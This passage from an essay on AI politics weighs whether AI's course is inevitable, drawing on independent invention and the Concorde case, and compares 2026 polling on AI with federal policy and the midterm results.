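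The mechanism is plausible, and oil-funded states offer some support for it, since many of them tax their citizens lightly and ignore them. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. Pensioners also have considerable political power in most democracies, although they don't work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners rely on institutions that still depend on everybody else. The theory gives a reason to protect democratic institutions before AI does most of the work, but it describes a possible future, and in 2026 people made all the decisions about pauses, releases and export controls.

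### Is the course of AI inevitable?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt. AI executives have often talked this way. In a January essay, Amodei called the transition "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

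Some evidence supports determinism. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. If one inventor had not done the work, another would have. Allan Dafoe argued in a 2015 article that competition has a similar effect on countries, because those that reject a technology with large military or economic advantages tend to lose to those that adopt it.

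This evidence shows that particular inventors and countries are often replaceable, but not that a technology's timing, safeguards or ownership are fixed. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only 14 entered airline service, and no airliner has been as fast since it retired in 2003. Supersonic airliners were expensive to run and offered little military advantage, so they were much easier to give up than AI would be. Even so, governments greatly changed what happened to a technology that engineers knew how to build.

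Some executives now reject, at least in part, the idea that AI's course is inevitable. Anthropic has said that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better versions of itself, "is not inevitable". But in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company's accompanying proposal for a global way to slow down was a genuine call to do so. In November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. According to Common Dreams, Fithian wants democratic governments to set the agenda instead of AI companies.

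Several groups benefit from the belief that AI's course is inevitable. Kinzinger argues in *AI Could Be Dangerous* that investors take a warning of enormous change as a sign that the boom is coming regardless and that they must not miss it. Companies can also use the belief to argue that rules are pointless, and ministers can use it to excuse having none. Campaigners benefit less, since people rarely donate to prevent something they think is certain. The belief's usefulness doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask people who hold it whether they mean that some country will eventually build more capable systems or that nothing can change when and how this happens. The first claim is likely true, but the events of 2026 contradict the second.

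### What voters want and what they get

In September 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The Associated Press also reported that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Two months later voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. They were also voting on many other issues, so the result does not show that they chose Democrats because of AI.

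So far, federal policy has not followed this opinion. In the month of the poll, the president rejected a slowdown and signed a voluntary accord. State governments have been more responsive. Nat Purser, who campaigns for audits, told the Associated Press that public engagement and new state laws had made her more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier.

A majority can lose on an issue if its members care less about it than their opponents do. Suppose 5% of the 64% of voters who think AI is moving too fast would change their vote over it, which is 3.2% of all voters. If 10% of the other 36% would vote against a politician for slowing AI down, that is 3.6% of all voters, so the politician does better by siding with the minority. Donations from the industry could add to that advantage.

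A policy can match public opinion without the public controlling it. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on American policy once they accounted for the views of the rich and of interest groups. Critics reply that average and rich Americans usually agree, so average citizens often get what they want. But people who get their way only when richer people agree with them do not control policy. AI will be a useful test of public control if most voters want to slow it down and the largest companies do not, but a less informative one if Congress passes only rules that those companies have already proposed.

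The midterms changed who can put bills to a vote. From January, Democrats will hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They can schedule hearings and pass bills through the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a Trump veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Voters will not choose another president until November 2028.
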